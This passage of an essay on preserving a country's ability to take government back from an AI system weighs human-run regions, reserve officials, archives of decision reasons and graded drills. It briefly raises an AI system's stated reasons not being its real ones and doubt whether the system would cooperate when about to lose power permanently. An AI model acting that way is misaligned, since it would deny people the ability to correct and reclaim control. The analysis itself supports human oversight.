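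Regular periods of human operation would give people practice in the whole job. If human administration cost 20 percent more than AI administration, having people run everything for one week a year would add about 0.4 percent to the yearly cost. But a week is too short to learn most of government. Officials could pay pensions and answer complaints, but they couldn't draft a budget, defend it in the legislature and find out a year later what they had got wrong.

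It might be better to leave one region under human government permanently. If the country had 20 regions of equal size, this would add 1 percent to the total cost. Officials could spend a few years there and see the results of their decisions, and experienced ones could train newcomers. The region would also show voters what human government was like, which would help preserve information and will as well as skill.

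Residents of the human-run region would have slower services and more mistakes. The country could compensate them with lower taxes or ask regions to volunteer. Comparing the regions could also mislead people. The AI-run regions might look better because they had more money, or the human-run region might look good only because its officials quietly asked the AI system what to do. Some powers, such as defence and the currency, can't easily be left to one region, so people would have to practise those in other ways.

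Reserve staff would let a country take over more than one region at a time. A reserve of 5,000 officials at $100,000 each would cost $500 million a year, or $10 per person in a country of 50 million. That is affordable, but a reserve that never seems to be needed would be easy to cut from the budget. The research on pilots suggests that reserve members would also lose their skills if they only watched the AI system work. They could avoid this by spending perhaps one year in three working in the human-run region, though able people may not want a career spent mostly waiting.

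Officials taking over would also need records of the reasons for past decisions, such as why one hospital gets twice as much money as another. Independent auditors can supply figures, but if the reasons exist only inside the AI system, the officials may cut the wrong budget. The country could require a short written reason for each large decision and keep copies that people can search without the system's help. This would produce a huge archive, and the stated reasons might not be the real ones. Reserve staff could test the archive by using it to prepare a region's budget and noting every question they couldn't answer from it.

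Drills would show whether these measures worked. If the law already requires yearly rehearsals, people still have to decide what counts as passing. As in guardianship law, they should have to govern acceptably, not as well as the AI system. A reasonable standard might be that pensions arrive within three days, hospitals stay open and officials can explain their largest decisions. Officials should get about as much notice as they would in a real reversal, which was five months in the worked case. A surprise drill would be unfairly difficult.

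Passing a drill would be weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose a full reversal involves 20 essential tasks, and officials have a 95 percent chance of managing each one. They would manage any given five 77 percent of the time, but all 20 only 36 percent of the time. A country that would probably fail at a full reversal could therefore still pass a drill covering five tasks. Passing in one region also wouldn't show that people could run every region at once, or cope with a war or a financial crisis. Nor would it show that the AI system would cooperate when it was about to lose power permanently.

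A failure in the drill would be more useful if people found out why it happened. If officials had the right figures but made bad decisions, they need training or experience. If they couldn't get the figures, the problem is the records. If banks and power companies ignored their orders, the institutions still exist but have lost their authority. And if the government cancels the drill every year because it would be inconvenient, the country may no longer be willing to take back control, even if its officials could.

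A failed drill would show only that people weren't ready that year, though supporters of the AI system would probably cite it as proof that people should never take power back. The government could respond by training more people, repeating the drill within six months, and delegating nothing further until they passed. If people kept failing at one task, the government could start taking that task back gradually while the AI system was still there to help.
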